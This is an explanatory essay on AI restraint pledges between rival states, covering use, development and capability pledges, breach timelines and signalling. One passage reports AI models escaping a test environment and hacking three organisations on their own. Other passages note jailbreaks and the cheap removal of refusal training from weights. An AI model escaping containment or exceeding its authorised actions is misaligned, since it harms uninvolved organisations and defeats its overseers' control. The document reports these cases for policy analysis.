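# Pledges on AI use and pledges on AI development: what each tells rival states

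## What a state promises when it promises restraint

A restraint pledge is a state's public promise, made without waiting for a treaty, not to do something with advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A government might make one to calm a rival that fears a surprise attack, or in the hope that the rival will respond with its own. "Advanced AI" means the large general-purpose systems that a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, now build. These systems write software, do scientific research and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Other states would like some assurance about them because they can also look for weaknesses in an enemy's networks or help plan a military operation.

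States made pledges of restraint on nuclear weapons before they made any on AI. On the day of its first nuclear test, in October 1964, China declared on its own that it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons. A state that makes a pledge alone chooses the words itself, asks for nothing in return, and can usually withdraw by saying so, or stop complying without saying so. States that make a treaty negotiate one text, sign it, and usually ratify it at home. The text often sets out how inspectors will check compliance and how much notice a party must give before it leaves, which is three months under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Two leaders can also make the same promise side by side, but this is not a treaty unless they mean to bind their states in law.

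A public pledge can sometimes bind a state legally. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself just by announcing, through its president and ministers, that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. When France announced a new series of tests in the Pacific in 1995, New Zealand went back to the court. The court dismissed the request because the 1974 case had concerned atmospheric tests and the new ones were underground.

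A rival has good reason to read closely even a promise that it cannot enforce. The wording determines which act would first break the pledge, and so what the rival's intelligence services should look for. It also shows what the government remains free to do. For example, a promise that AI will not *make* launch decisions still allows AI to recommend them. A public promise also makes cheating somewhat more awkward, because ministries turn it into internal orders and an official who wants to break it has to persuade colleagues who know what the government said. A determined government can still overcome these obstacles.

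### From chips to a working system

Knowing how an AI system is built makes it easier to see what a state could promise not to do. The developer first buys or rents specialised chips, tens or hundreds of thousands for the largest projects, and houses them in a data centre, a building with enough power, cooling and cabling for the chips to work as one machine.

The developer then trains the model, which starts as an enormous set of numbers, called weights, with random values. The computer runs a passage of text through the model, which guesses the next token (a word or a piece of one). A training program measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of tokens, the model guesses well and has learned grammar, facts and a fair amount of programming. The developer then trains it further on tasks such as repairing a program or proving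 a theorem, strengthening whatever led to success.

The usual measure of this effort is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training the model. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token. A model with a trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or roughly 10^26. (Many current models use only some of their weights for each token, which lowers the count.) If 100,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, training takes about a month. With 10,000 chips, it takes more than nine months.

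Training an AI model produces a file of weights. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, whether they trained, bought, downloaded or stole it.

Inference is running a trained model to get answers or actions from it. It takes about two operations per weight per token, so a thousand-token reply from the same trillion-weight model takes around 2 × 10^15 operations, whether it contains a recipe or a list of targets. The training run used as many operations as 50 billion such replies.

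The last step is deployment, in which someone connects the model to users and other software, perhaps also to a drone or a command post, and decides what it may do without human approval. A model with the same weights can serve as an office assistant or a military planner, depending on its instructions, connections and permissions.

A government could promise restraint at any step in developing or using AI. It could promise not to build data centres above a certain size, train models with more than a certain amount of compute, keep copies of certain weights, run models for a certain purpose, or use AI in a particular chain of command.

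### Two examples

Suppose a nuclear power promises never to let AI decide on a nuclear launch, which is close to what Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed in November 2024. This is a use pledge, a promise not to use AI for a named purpose or in a named way, whatever systems the state holds. The pledge still allows the state to train the most capable model in the world, and even to install it in the command bunker, as long as a human makes the launch decision. If the system is already connected, the state could break the promise just by changing a permission.

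Now suppose that the same state promises not to train any model with more than 10^27 operations. This is a development pledge, a promise not to carry out certain training, research or construction. A model that goes over the limit breaks the pledge whether it is meant for cancer research or for war. Breaking the pledge would also be slow, since on the figures above, 100,000 chips would have to run for more than nine months to reach the limit.

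Pledges on AI use and pledges on AI development address different fears. A rival that worries about a machine starting a war by mistake has reason to welcome a pledge on use. That pledge offers little reassurance if the rival expects to fall too far behind to catch up, because the other state can keep it fully and still build whatever it likes.

### What governments have promised so far

The United States and China took their first formal steps on AI under President Trump's second administration in September 2026. They held an initial dialogue during their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that week, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026),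 in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The summit brought "no major breakthroughs", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), though the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

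The two accounts even use different names for the technology. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The notice from China's state news agency, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. The difference matters because researchers and campaigners generally use "superintelligence" for a future system that far surpasses human beings, whereas the White House now uses it for AI as a whole. Two governments could therefore promise restraint on "super intelligence" and mean quite different systems.

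Neither the dialogue nor the channel is a restraint pledge, because neither forbids anything. A state could honour both while training any model and using it for any purpose. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who worked on the channel before the summit, later described somewhat wider aims. In November he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be closer to AI development, but a state that shares its testing methods has not agreed to train any less. American officials have also set limits on how far they will go. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, warning that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

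The nearest thing to a pledge concerned AI use. After the leaders met again in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Neither Washington nor Beijing limited its own AI training in the September statements, as the press reported them, and Trump's position leaned against such limits. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that on the morning of the summit talks Trump wrote of wanting to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and added that China took the same view. Hours later Xi spoke of keeping the development of AI "always under human control". That phrase mentions development, but it is so broad that it is hard to name an act that would break it. By the end of the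 month Trump had unveiled a voluntary AI safety pact and backed building more data centres, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

Calls for limits on AI development have come mostly from people who cannot commit a state. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence in the United States and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The bill is still a proposal, but if Congress passed it, rival states could read it as a kind of pledge, enforced by American courts and inspectors. The same day, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, the campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026) called on all governments to prohibit superintelligence without waiting for another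 warning shot. Earlier that month, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, had announced slowdowns of their own, but a company's promise does not bind its government.

When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, addressed the UN Security Council, the suggested starting point was again a rule about use. Roytburg describes a sequence in which states would first agree on a small step, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then set up a global alert system. The political scientist Sarah Kreps observed in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes strong joint action very difficult. Diplomacy would understandably start with a ban on one use,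 because it leaves most of that competition alone.

Another government may have promised, with less publicity, to limit its AI training, but that would hardly change a rival's plans unless the government has the chips to train frontier models. In their public dealings, the United States and China have so far offered limits only on their use of AI.

That may simply be the kind of promise states find easiest to give. Whether it is the kind a rival should most want depends on two things. The first is how much better the rival can tell, after hearing the promise and watching for a year, whether the state is keeping its word or cheating. The second is whether the rival would discover any cheating while it can still respond, or only after the harm is done.

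## Where using an AI system ends and building one begins

Governments often don't specify which act would break a promise, but China was unusually exact about autonomous weapons in 2018. At UN talks on 13 April, its delegation said it wanted to negotiate a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, and stressed that the ban was "limited to use only". On the same day, according to CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. When the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition that opposes such weapons, asked the delegation about its position, it replied that it supported a ban on use, but not on development or production. The contest was therefore consistent with China's position, and a rival that expected the proposed ban to mean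 fewer drones would have misunderstood it.

### Three kinds of promise

*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) discusses agreements that would regulate the "development, capabilities, or usage" of advanced AI agents. Pledges can be divided in the same way. Besides use pledges and development pledges, a state can make a capability pledge, which is a promise not to hold systems that can do certain things. The pledge applies however the state obtained the system, whether it trained, bought, downloaded or stole it.

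A pledge to limit AI development may not limit capability, even though people usually want to limit training in order to limit what the trained model can do. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a ceiling on the compute used to train any one system. He points out that such a ceiling would not pause progress, even if it were lower than what developers commonly use, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. A state could comply fully with the ceiling and still have a more capable system every year.

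A capability pledge would rule out the result itself, but it is harder to write. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, says it would be preferable to limit training by what the trained system can do, but it limits compute instead because compute is an available proxy. Inspectors can count chips and hours, but they can only find out what a model can do by testing it, and tests may miss some capabilities.

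*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for secure devices that would control what AI chips may do, contains two possible wordings for a pledge. A state could guarantee that it will not create new models that exceed existing capabilities, or it could show that a given model has not exceeded a set score on an automated test. A state that promises only not to "create" such a model could steal one without breaking its promise, so a true capability pledge needs a verb such as "hold" or "possess".

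### The last permitted step

Roughly six steps lead to harm from an AI system: research, training (after building a data centre, if the state lacks one), holding the weights, testing, deployment and use. A rival can classify any pledge by the last step the pledge permits.

The later that step comes, the less time a state needs to go from keeping its promise to causing the harm the promise was meant to prevent. Suppose a state with no large data centre has promised not to build one. Finke puts the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far at around four months. A training run of 10^27 operations on 100,000 chips then takes more than nine months, at the chip speeds assumed earlier. The state would therefore not have the model until more than a year after it started to cheat. A state that has already installed a model, and has promised only not to use it, could start using it as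 soon as it gave the order.

This gap also limits how much warning a rival can get. Warning time is the gap minus the time the rival takes, once the breach begins, to become confident that it is under way. A rival that notices forbidden construction after two months still has about eleven months left, but one that takes two months to trace a cyberattack gets no warning, because the damage has already happened.

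| Promise | Last step the state may take | What remains before harm |
|---|---|---|
| To build no data centre above a set size | Training in smaller centres | Construction, training and deployment, more than a year on the figures above |
| To start no training run planned to pass 10^27 operations | Finishing the data centre and the training software | Nine months or more of training on 100,000 chips, then deployment |
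| To hold no model able to break into well-defended networks | Holding a weaker model | Months of further training, or a few hours if the state can steal the weights |
| To connect no AI to nuclear command | Training, holding and testing the system | Installation, perhaps days |
| To let no AI decide on a launch | Connecting the system | A change of permission, perhaps minutes |

A small change in a pledge's wording can greatly change when in the sequence a state breaches it. A state that promises not to *exceed* 10^27 operations in a training run could train for nine months without breaching the pledge until the last hours. If it instead promises not to *start* a run that it plans to take past that limit, it breaches the pledge as soon as the run begins. A rival could then object nine months earlier, but it would have to prove what the state was planning.

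The understanding that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting, that humans would always be involved in military decisions that use AI, applies very late in the sequence. A state could train a system to select targets, test it, and install it in every command post and still comply, as long as an officer had a part in each decision. In a working paper for UN arms talks, China (2025) said that the "development and application" of military AI should contribute to peace and comply with international law. This covers development but, like Xi's call to keep AI under human control, forbids no particular step in the sequence.

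### Between the finished model and the attack

The test is hardest to apply after a state has a capable general model but before it has done anything hostile with it. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model GPT-5.4 for vetted security specialists. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a narrower set of tasks) to refuse fewer requests for legitimate security work. The new version could also analyse compiled software without the source code. OpenAI made it for defenders, but a government could adapt a general model for attack in much the same way.

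Adapting a model by fine-tuning is quick. It typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that is at most 10^24 operations, which 10,000 chips can perform in just under three days.

Fine-tuning counts as development because it changes a model's weights. But if a development pledge covers only large training runs, a state could still fine-tune a model a few days before an attack. The proposed superintelligence agreement would address part of this problem by banning further training of existing models above 10^23 operations. Under that limit, at six operations per weight per token, a state could still train a trillion-weight model on about 17 billion more tokens, which is a great deal of text about one subject.

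A state may be able to make a model more capable without changing its weights. OpenAI reports that elaborate "harnesses", software that wraps around a model and directs its work, have drawn increasingly strong abilities out of existing models by using more compute for inference. This involves no training, so a development pledge about training does not apply. A capability pledge might apply if its wording covers the model together with its tools.

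*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) separates training that makes a model better at a particular task from alignment training, which changes how the model tends to behave but not its knowledge or core abilities. OpenAI's cyber version involved both kinds of change. If a state has promised not to hold a model with a certain ability, it breaks that promise by teaching a model the ability. Removing a refusal is not a new breach, because the state was already in violation by holding a model with that ability.

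A military will want to rehearse before it attacks anyone. In 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview access to a test network and directed it to attack, and the model carried out attacks in several stages. A state could do the same with an AI cyber weapon on a copy of a rival's power grid. A pledge not to attack other countries' networks with AI would allow this rehearsal, and the state would then only have to change the target to carry out a real attack. If the state had instead pledged not to use AI for offensive cyber operations at all, a rival could reasonably call the rehearsal a breach, though the state would probably call it a test of its own defences.

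AI systems do not always stay on the test network. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had escaped a test and hacked three organisations, a week after OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations on their own*, 2026). In early December, the European Commission was still assessing both companies' replies to its questions (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). If a military had run such a test after promising that its AI would never attack foreign networks, it could have broken the promise without anyone ordering an attack. A promise never to *order* such an attack would not have been broken, but the victim would have had trouble telling an accident from an ordered attack, at least at first.

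A state can also deploy a system and leave it idle. If it connects an AI to its air defences with firing switched off, it has broken a promise not to deploy such a system, but not a promise not to let AI fire. However, an "idle" system may still be running all day, reading radar data and ranking targets for when someone switches firing on. If officers look at those rankings, they are already using the system, though a pledge about AI *decisions* would still allow it.

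### Abilities that a state never set out to build

The purpose of training is a poor basis for a development pledge. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Its skill at finding and exploiting flaws in software came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. A state that had promised not to train AI for cyberattack could have built the same model without breaking its promise.

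If the state had made a capability pledge instead, it would have broken the pledge by accident, and might not have known until somebody ran the right test. A workable capability pledge therefore has to include a duty to test and a rule for what happens if a test finds a forbidden ability. For example, the state might have a month to delete the weights or train the ability away. Without such a rule, an honest government that finds a forbidden ability has a reason to keep quiet about it.

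Copied weights cause the opposite difficulty, since a state may hold a system it never trained. It could download an openly released model, or steal a file of a few terabytes from a rival's developer, without breaking a development pledge. A state can also train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that distillation and the reuse of existing models can yield comparable abilities with much less compute, possibly below any legal threshold. The superintelligence agreement aims only to prevent large modifications to weights that are already public, since its drafters accept that nobody can feasibly stop people from using them.

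A capability pledge does cover copies, but it is an odd promise when the dangerous model is public, because a government could delete its own copy and download another within the day. The government would also have to specify whose systems count. Private companies build most of the leading American models, and a rival may not care whether a model belongs to a company or to the state. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The analysts consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, so a promise about only the government's own systems would not have reassured them much.

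Using AI to do AI research is both use and development. When a model writes training software or proposes a better algorithm, its operators are using a finished system to build the next one. This work need not involve a large training run, so a limit on training compute may not cover it. The draft superintelligence agreement would restrict research on better algorithms separately. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that states could agree to limit AI agents' ability to carry out "uncontrollably rapid automated AI research".

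A state's promise not to use AI for AI research is worded as a use pledge, but it applies to research, the earliest step in the sequence, when a breach may still be many months from doing harm. A pledge's wording is therefore an unreliable guide to how much time it gives a rival. Most use pledges concern weapons and so apply late in the sequence, but this one applies early because the forbidden use is itself a way of building AI.

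### Promising that a model will refuse

A government can also make promises about how its models behave. Developers already write model specifications, which set out how a model should act, and train their models to follow them. A state could require its developers to add a rule that the model must never help attack another country's power grid, and then announce the requirement.

In a 2025 article on the website of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, campaigners for international "red lines" on AI distinguish unacceptable uses from unacceptable behaviours (OECD's *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*). A rule about use restricts people, but they may still have a system that can do the forbidden thing. A rule about behaviour requires the system to be designed to refuse, even when someone explicitly orders it to act.

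Maas and Olasunkanmi would tie such refusals to international law. They propose AI agents that obey the state's instructions except where an action would breach a designated treaty, so that in principle the state would keep its promise automatically. *Mind The Gap* (2026) questions the scheme's technical assumption that a model can reflect on a legal problem and decide to refuse.

Whether developers could build such agents is uncertain. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought it probably feasible, for the models of the time, to build AI that refuses to violate international agreements, given a few years of research and substantial effort. They warned that it might be extremely difficult for more capable systems. The article on the OECD's website says of whether developers can show that a large language model will never cross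 a red line that "probably they cannot", because nobody can fully trace how these models reach their outputs and people keep finding prompts that get around the safeguards. The two judgements are compatible because training a model to refuse most of the time is much easier than proving that it always will.

A rival also has to worry about more than outsiders with clever prompts, because the state that made the promise has the weights. Patell and Guest note that anyone with the weights can cheaply undo the training that usually makes models refuse. The state could also have kept a copy from before that training. By the test of the last permitted step, then, a promise about refusals lets a state train and deploy a fully capable model, and harm may be only a few days away once it decides to cheat. Such a promise is still slightly better than one about use, because removing the refusals is itself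 a breach and comes before the attack.

Refusals may be more useful against unauthorised acts. Patell and Guest mention permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons that stop an individual from firing one without authorisation but do not stop the military as a whole. A model that refuses could similarly obstruct a reckless officer, but it would do less against a determined government.

### Taking an option away for good

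Patell and Guest look for something stronger than a promise that a government can reverse. They start from the fear that the United States might build AI powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival, and ask how it could reassure those countries that it would not do so. One answer, which they call a foreclosure guarantee, is to take an action now that would make the threatening act difficult or impossible later.

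One version limits capabilities, so that American systems would be unable, for example, to design revolutionary weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks. Since such abilities may appear by themselves as models improve, developers would have to actively remove or suppress them. Devices attached to the chips might one day enforce this, but the technology may need several more years of development. The other version limits propensities, meaning what a system tends to do. Systems could have the dangerous abilities but would reliably refuse to use them, even if the operator asked.

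The propensity version depends on refusals, and Patell and Guest regard reliable refusal as an unsolved technical problem, so a government acting in good faith could still fail to keep its promise.

Both versions would be hard to prove. A rival would have to believe that every American system it knows about lacks the ability or the inclination to do harm, and that there are no capable systems it does not know about. A single hidden model would defeat the guarantee, however well inspectors had checked the others. Ruling one out might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country to make sure there are no secret data centres. The United States would also want to stop inspectors from learning how to build better models.

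Even a perfect guarantee about AI systems might not cover what people make with their help. A model that refuses to design a missile could still help engineers develop a lighter alloy or a better sensor, which they could then use in a missile without the model's help. To cover such cases, the guarantee would have to restrict any research with a possible military application, and the state would lose much of what it wants from AI, including beneficial science. Of the difficulties that Patell and Guest describe, this one seems the least likely to be solved by better engineering, because it comes from the usefulness of the research itself.

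A safe model may help to build a successor that is not safe. Patell and Guest consider a rule that each system would help to create the next only if the next carried the same guarantee. They expect this to be extremely hard to achieve and dangerous in itself. Researchers want to be able to change an AI system's goals if something goes wrong, and a method for making principles permanent could make bad ones permanent.

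Patell and Guest still see some value in weaker measures. Writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications would signal American intentions, even if officials could get around it fairly easily. The government could add a public procedure for changing the specification, audits whenever someone removes a guarantee, and strict limits on who may use the unguarded version. These measures would not make an attack impossible, but they would require some paperwork and involve people who might object before anyone could go from the last permitted step to causing harm.

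### How much of the distinction is left

The line between using AI and building it is clearest for a state that does not yet have a capable general model. To get one, it must obtain chips, build a data centre and train for months, or else steal the weights. A state that keeps a promise not to build a model or hold a stolen one remains far from being able to carry out most forbidden uses.

Once a state has the model, much of the gap between developing an AI cyber weapon and using one disappears. Adapting the model takes days, and connecting it may take less. A pledge not to *develop* such a weapon then gives a rival barely more time than a pledge not to use one, even though it sounds much stronger. The United States and China are already in this position, because their companies have such models. For them, the distinction between use and development is still useful for pledges about construction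 and large training runs, where a breach takes months, but much less useful for pledges about particular weapons.

Scher and Thiergart reached a related conclusion in their work on verification. They argued that what states need to limit depends on whether the danger comes from the original training, later adaptation, or inference. They hoped it would come from the original training, which usually needs the most compute and is therefore the easiest to monitor. But they expected times when much of the risk would come from running existing models, and thought governing AI would then be far harder. A limit on training could still hold back the next model. For models a state already has, a rival would have to rely on promises about use, or persuade the state to delete the weights and somehow show that no copies remain.

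## How much a pledge tells a rival, and how early

The case for preferring limits on building (development and capability pledges taken together) to use pledges rests on four premises:

1. Until the moment when cheating would pay, a state that means to keep a use pledge looks the same as one that does not.
2. A state that breaks a limit on building needs time, and has to do things that others can see.
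3. Rivals can tell correctly what those acts mean.
4. Rivals can do something useful with the time they gain.

The argument depends on all four premises. A rival gains nothing from seeing a forbidden data centre being built if it mistakes the building for an ordinary one or cannot respond. Later sections test each premise against the evidence.

Together the premises support two separate claims, that a limit on building gives a rival more information about whether the state is keeping its word and that it gives earlier warning of a breach. A pledge can provide one of these without the other. If victims could always prove within a day who had attacked them, they could easily check a use pledge, but they would still learn of every breach too late to prevent the damage.

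### What the words are worth

Suppose a government announces that it will never use AI to attack another country's nuclear forces. A government planning such an attack would say the same thing as an honest one, because the announcement is easy to make and may put the victim off its guard. Scholars of international relations call such statements cheap talk. Patell and Guest give private diplomatic assurances as the standard example, though they do not think them worthless. If officials stress the same peaceful aims for years, a rival gets weak evidence about what their government wants, and regular meetings help the rival notice when those aims change.

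A government can make a pledge more believable by attaching a cost to it. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways of doing this. Leaders tie their hands when they make a commitment that will hurt them later if they break it, typically because voters at home would punish them. They sink costs when they bear them at the outset, for example by mobilising troops. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noticed that these methods differ both in when the state bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on what it does afterwards. That makes four possible combinations, of which scholars had discussed only two.

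| Signal | When the state pays | Does the cost depend on its later conduct? | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Money already spent on training models to refuse attacks |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Ten years of funding for an inspectorate, which the state cannot cancel |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the state pays only if it breaks its word | A public promise that would embarrass the government |
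| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the state recovers something if it keeps its word | A deposit that a third country holds |

Governments often send several of these signals at once. In October 1962, President Kennedy announced both the blockade of Cuba and the evacuation of families from the American base at Guantanamo Bay. Quek counts the evacuation as a reducible cost, because an evacuation is an immediate burden but reduces the losses if war comes. Soviet military intelligence also reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties, which was one of the key reports to reach Nikita Khrushchev just before he decided to propose a settlement. He could learn from such preparations because a president who was bluffing had less reason to make them.

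Quek also tested the four signals on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened war over a piece of territory and that the threat involved a cost of 0, 2 or 10 out of 10. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat. All four signals made the threat more believable at a cost of 10, but only reducible costs did at a cost of 2. The experiment tested only threats, and people may respond differently to a promise not to attack. In an earlier bargaining game run by Quek, players were as likely to give way without a sunk-cost signal as with one.

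### Why an aggressive state can afford to look restrained

Patell and Guest doubt that most of these signals would work for very powerful AI. They start from an extreme case in which one state is about to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way against every rival indefinitely. A rival has to decide whether to attack before that happens, without knowing whether the state is restrained and would leave it alone, or aggressive and would exploit the advantage.

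Some invented numbers show how the model works. Suppose each side would lose 20 in a war now. If the rival were dominated later, it would lose 100. An aggressive state would gain 50 from dominating it, while a restrained state would gain nothing. If the rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the other state is aggressive, it expects to lose 30 by waiting and 20 by attacking, so it attacks. It would hold back if that chance fell below 20%.

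Now suppose the state gives up 10 to prove its good faith. A restrained state would do this, since losing 10 is better than losing 20 in a war. An aggressive state would be even more willing, because it would end up 40 ahead. Raising the amount to 30 makes the problem worse, because the restrained state would then rather accept the war, while the aggressive one would still come out 20 ahead. Patell and Guest prove that in their model no sunk cost can separate the two kinds of state. They expect installment costs to fail for the same reason.

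Tying hands works better in the model because only a state that breaks its promise is penalized. With a penalty above 50, even an aggressive state would have no reason to dominate. Both kinds of state would then make the promise, so it would not show the rival which kind it faced, but the rival would not need to know. The exception is an aggressive state that fears leaving its lead unused even more than it fears a war. If the penalty were large enough, such a state would refuse to make the promise, and its refusal would reveal that it was aggressive.

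A penalty that large is hard to find. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain from it. Foreign governments could do little to punish a state that dominated them. Voters and governments would also have to know that the promise had been broken, and in "extraordinary circumstances" a president can limit notice of a covert operation to eight leading members of Congress. A 2014 bill, which never became law, aimed to involve Congress in decisions about any "significant armed conflict". It defined this as combat that involved members of the armed forces and that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. A first strike with AI-derived weapons might involve no soldiers and be over much sooner.

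A deposit would not depend on voters. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it had little control, and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. Patell and Guest consider reducible costs like this among the more promising signals, but they see several difficulties. If the deposit has a fixed return date, an aggressive state knows how long to wait. A deposit that seems huge today might be trivial to a country that AI had made much richer. And a state strong enough to dominate its rivals might simply take the chips back, although it would have to strike the host and its victim at the same time.

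Several of these difficulties stem from what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. The state sends its signal now, but the signal has to remain credible in a future where the state is much stronger and the same penalty hurts it less. They also describe a type shift problem, in which officials can be replaced or change their minds, so a rival may judge today's intentions correctly and still be wrong later. If a restrained state had only a 5% chance each year of turning aggressive, the chance that it would do so at some point in ten years would be about 40%.

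Both problems are worse for use pledges. A new government may inherit a system that its predecessor pledged not to use. If its predecessor had instead kept a limit on building, the new government would have to spend months acquiring the system, and would be no stronger in the meantime.

A limit on building also changes the incentives for an aggressive state in the model. Without such a limit, the state can burn 10, or even 30, and still gain overall, because it gets the decisive advantage. If it keeps a promise not to build the system, it never gets that advantage, so pretending to be restrained means giving up what it wanted. Patell and Guest set this option aside because they ask how a state could reassure others even after obtaining powerful AI. Their doubts about signalling therefore apply mainly to promises about use.

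Even a use pledge has a better chance of preventing war when the rival is unsure about more than the other state's intentions. Real governments do not know whether AI can bring such an advantage, or who would get it first. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that the advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the other state would get it, and a 30% chance that the other state would then exploit it. Multiplying these gives a 9% chance of being exploited, well below the 20% at which the rival in the example would attack. Patell and Guest argue that under this sort of uncertainty the pledging state needs to prove much less, and that raising a rival's confidence somewhat might be enough to prevent a war.

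### What a quiet year shows

After a state announces a pledge, a rival can watch what the state does. How much the rival learns depends on how likely its observations would be if the state were cheating, compared with how likely they would be if the state were honest. If they are equally likely either way, the rival learns nothing about whether the state is cheating.

Suppose a state promises not to attack power grids with AI, and a rival puts the chance that it will cheat at 30%. If a year passes without a crisis and nobody attacks a grid, the rival's estimate stays at 30%, because even a dishonest state would have had no reason to attack yet.

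Suppose the state has instead promised not to train models above a certain size, and the rival sees a 30% chance that it will secretly do so this year. The rival's intelligence services would notice such a project 60% of the time and raise a false alarm about an honest state 5% of the time. Among 1,000 states in this position, the services would miss 120 of the 300 that cheat and raise no alarm about 665 of the 700 that are honest. After a year without an alarm, the chance that the state is cheating is therefore 120 in 785, or about 15%. The services would raise an alarm about 180 cheating states and 35 honest ones, so after an alarm the chance of cheating is about 84%.

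The result depends heavily on how good the intelligence services are. With the same starting estimate and the same rate of false alarms:

| Chance of noticing a breach | Estimate after a quiet year | Estimate after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | 46% |
| 20% | 27% | 63% |
| 60% | 15% | 84% |
| 90% | 4% | 89% |

If the intelligence services notice only one breach in ten, the rival learns hardly more from a limit on building than from a use pledge. A year without an alarm barely lowers its estimate of the chance of a breach, and even an alarm is more likely to be false than true. In the war example, a 60% chance of noticing a breach would bring that estimate below 20%, the level at which the rival attacks, but a 10% or 20% chance would not.

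Nuclear inspectors have worked with figures in this range. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its 2001 glossary of inspection terms defined a "high" chance of detection as 90% and a "low" one as 20%, and gave the usual rate of false alarms as 5% or less. But these figures were for checking the accounts of declared material at sites inspectors could visit. Detecting secret facilities is much harder. Listner, Canty and colleagues attribute later reforms of the inspection system to its failure to detect Iraq's clandestine nuclear weapons programme, in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*. Whether a rival searching for a secret AI project would do better depends on the traces that training and construction leave.

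A second quiet year at 60% detection would lower the estimate from 15% to about 7% if the rival's chances of noticing in the two years were independent. Often they would not be, because a state that has found a good hiding place can keep using it, and the rival may keep missing the same building for the same reason.

The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of data centres a rival watches. Suppose it watches 20 that all comply with a pledge, and each has a 5% chance of causing a false alarm in a given year. The rival then has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm that year. Data centres are particularly easy to misread because almost all of them have an ordinary commercial use. In the late nineteenth century, governments studied new railways near their frontiers for signs of an attack, and lines with no commercial value alarmed them most because only an army would want one.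 A large AI data centre rarely offers such a clear clue.

Pledges on use can also become more informative if the state is tempted to break them. Suppose that in some crisis a dishonest state would attack a power grid half the time. If no attack comes, the rival's estimate of the chance that the state is dishonest falls from 30% to about 18%. That is nearly as far as it falls after a year in which no breach of the limit on building is detected, given a 60% chance of detection. Promises about everyday conduct, such as not using AI to steal commercial secrets, test the state every week. So the premise that honest and dishonest states look alike holds best for rare, catastrophic uses, which are the ones the rival most needs to know about. The rival can learn about those from the state's behaviour only by living through a crisis, and only if it can recognise a breach.

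### If the state simply waits

A dishonest state could keep to a limit on AI development for years and break it once its rivals had relaxed, so a year without violations would show less about its intentions than the example suggested.

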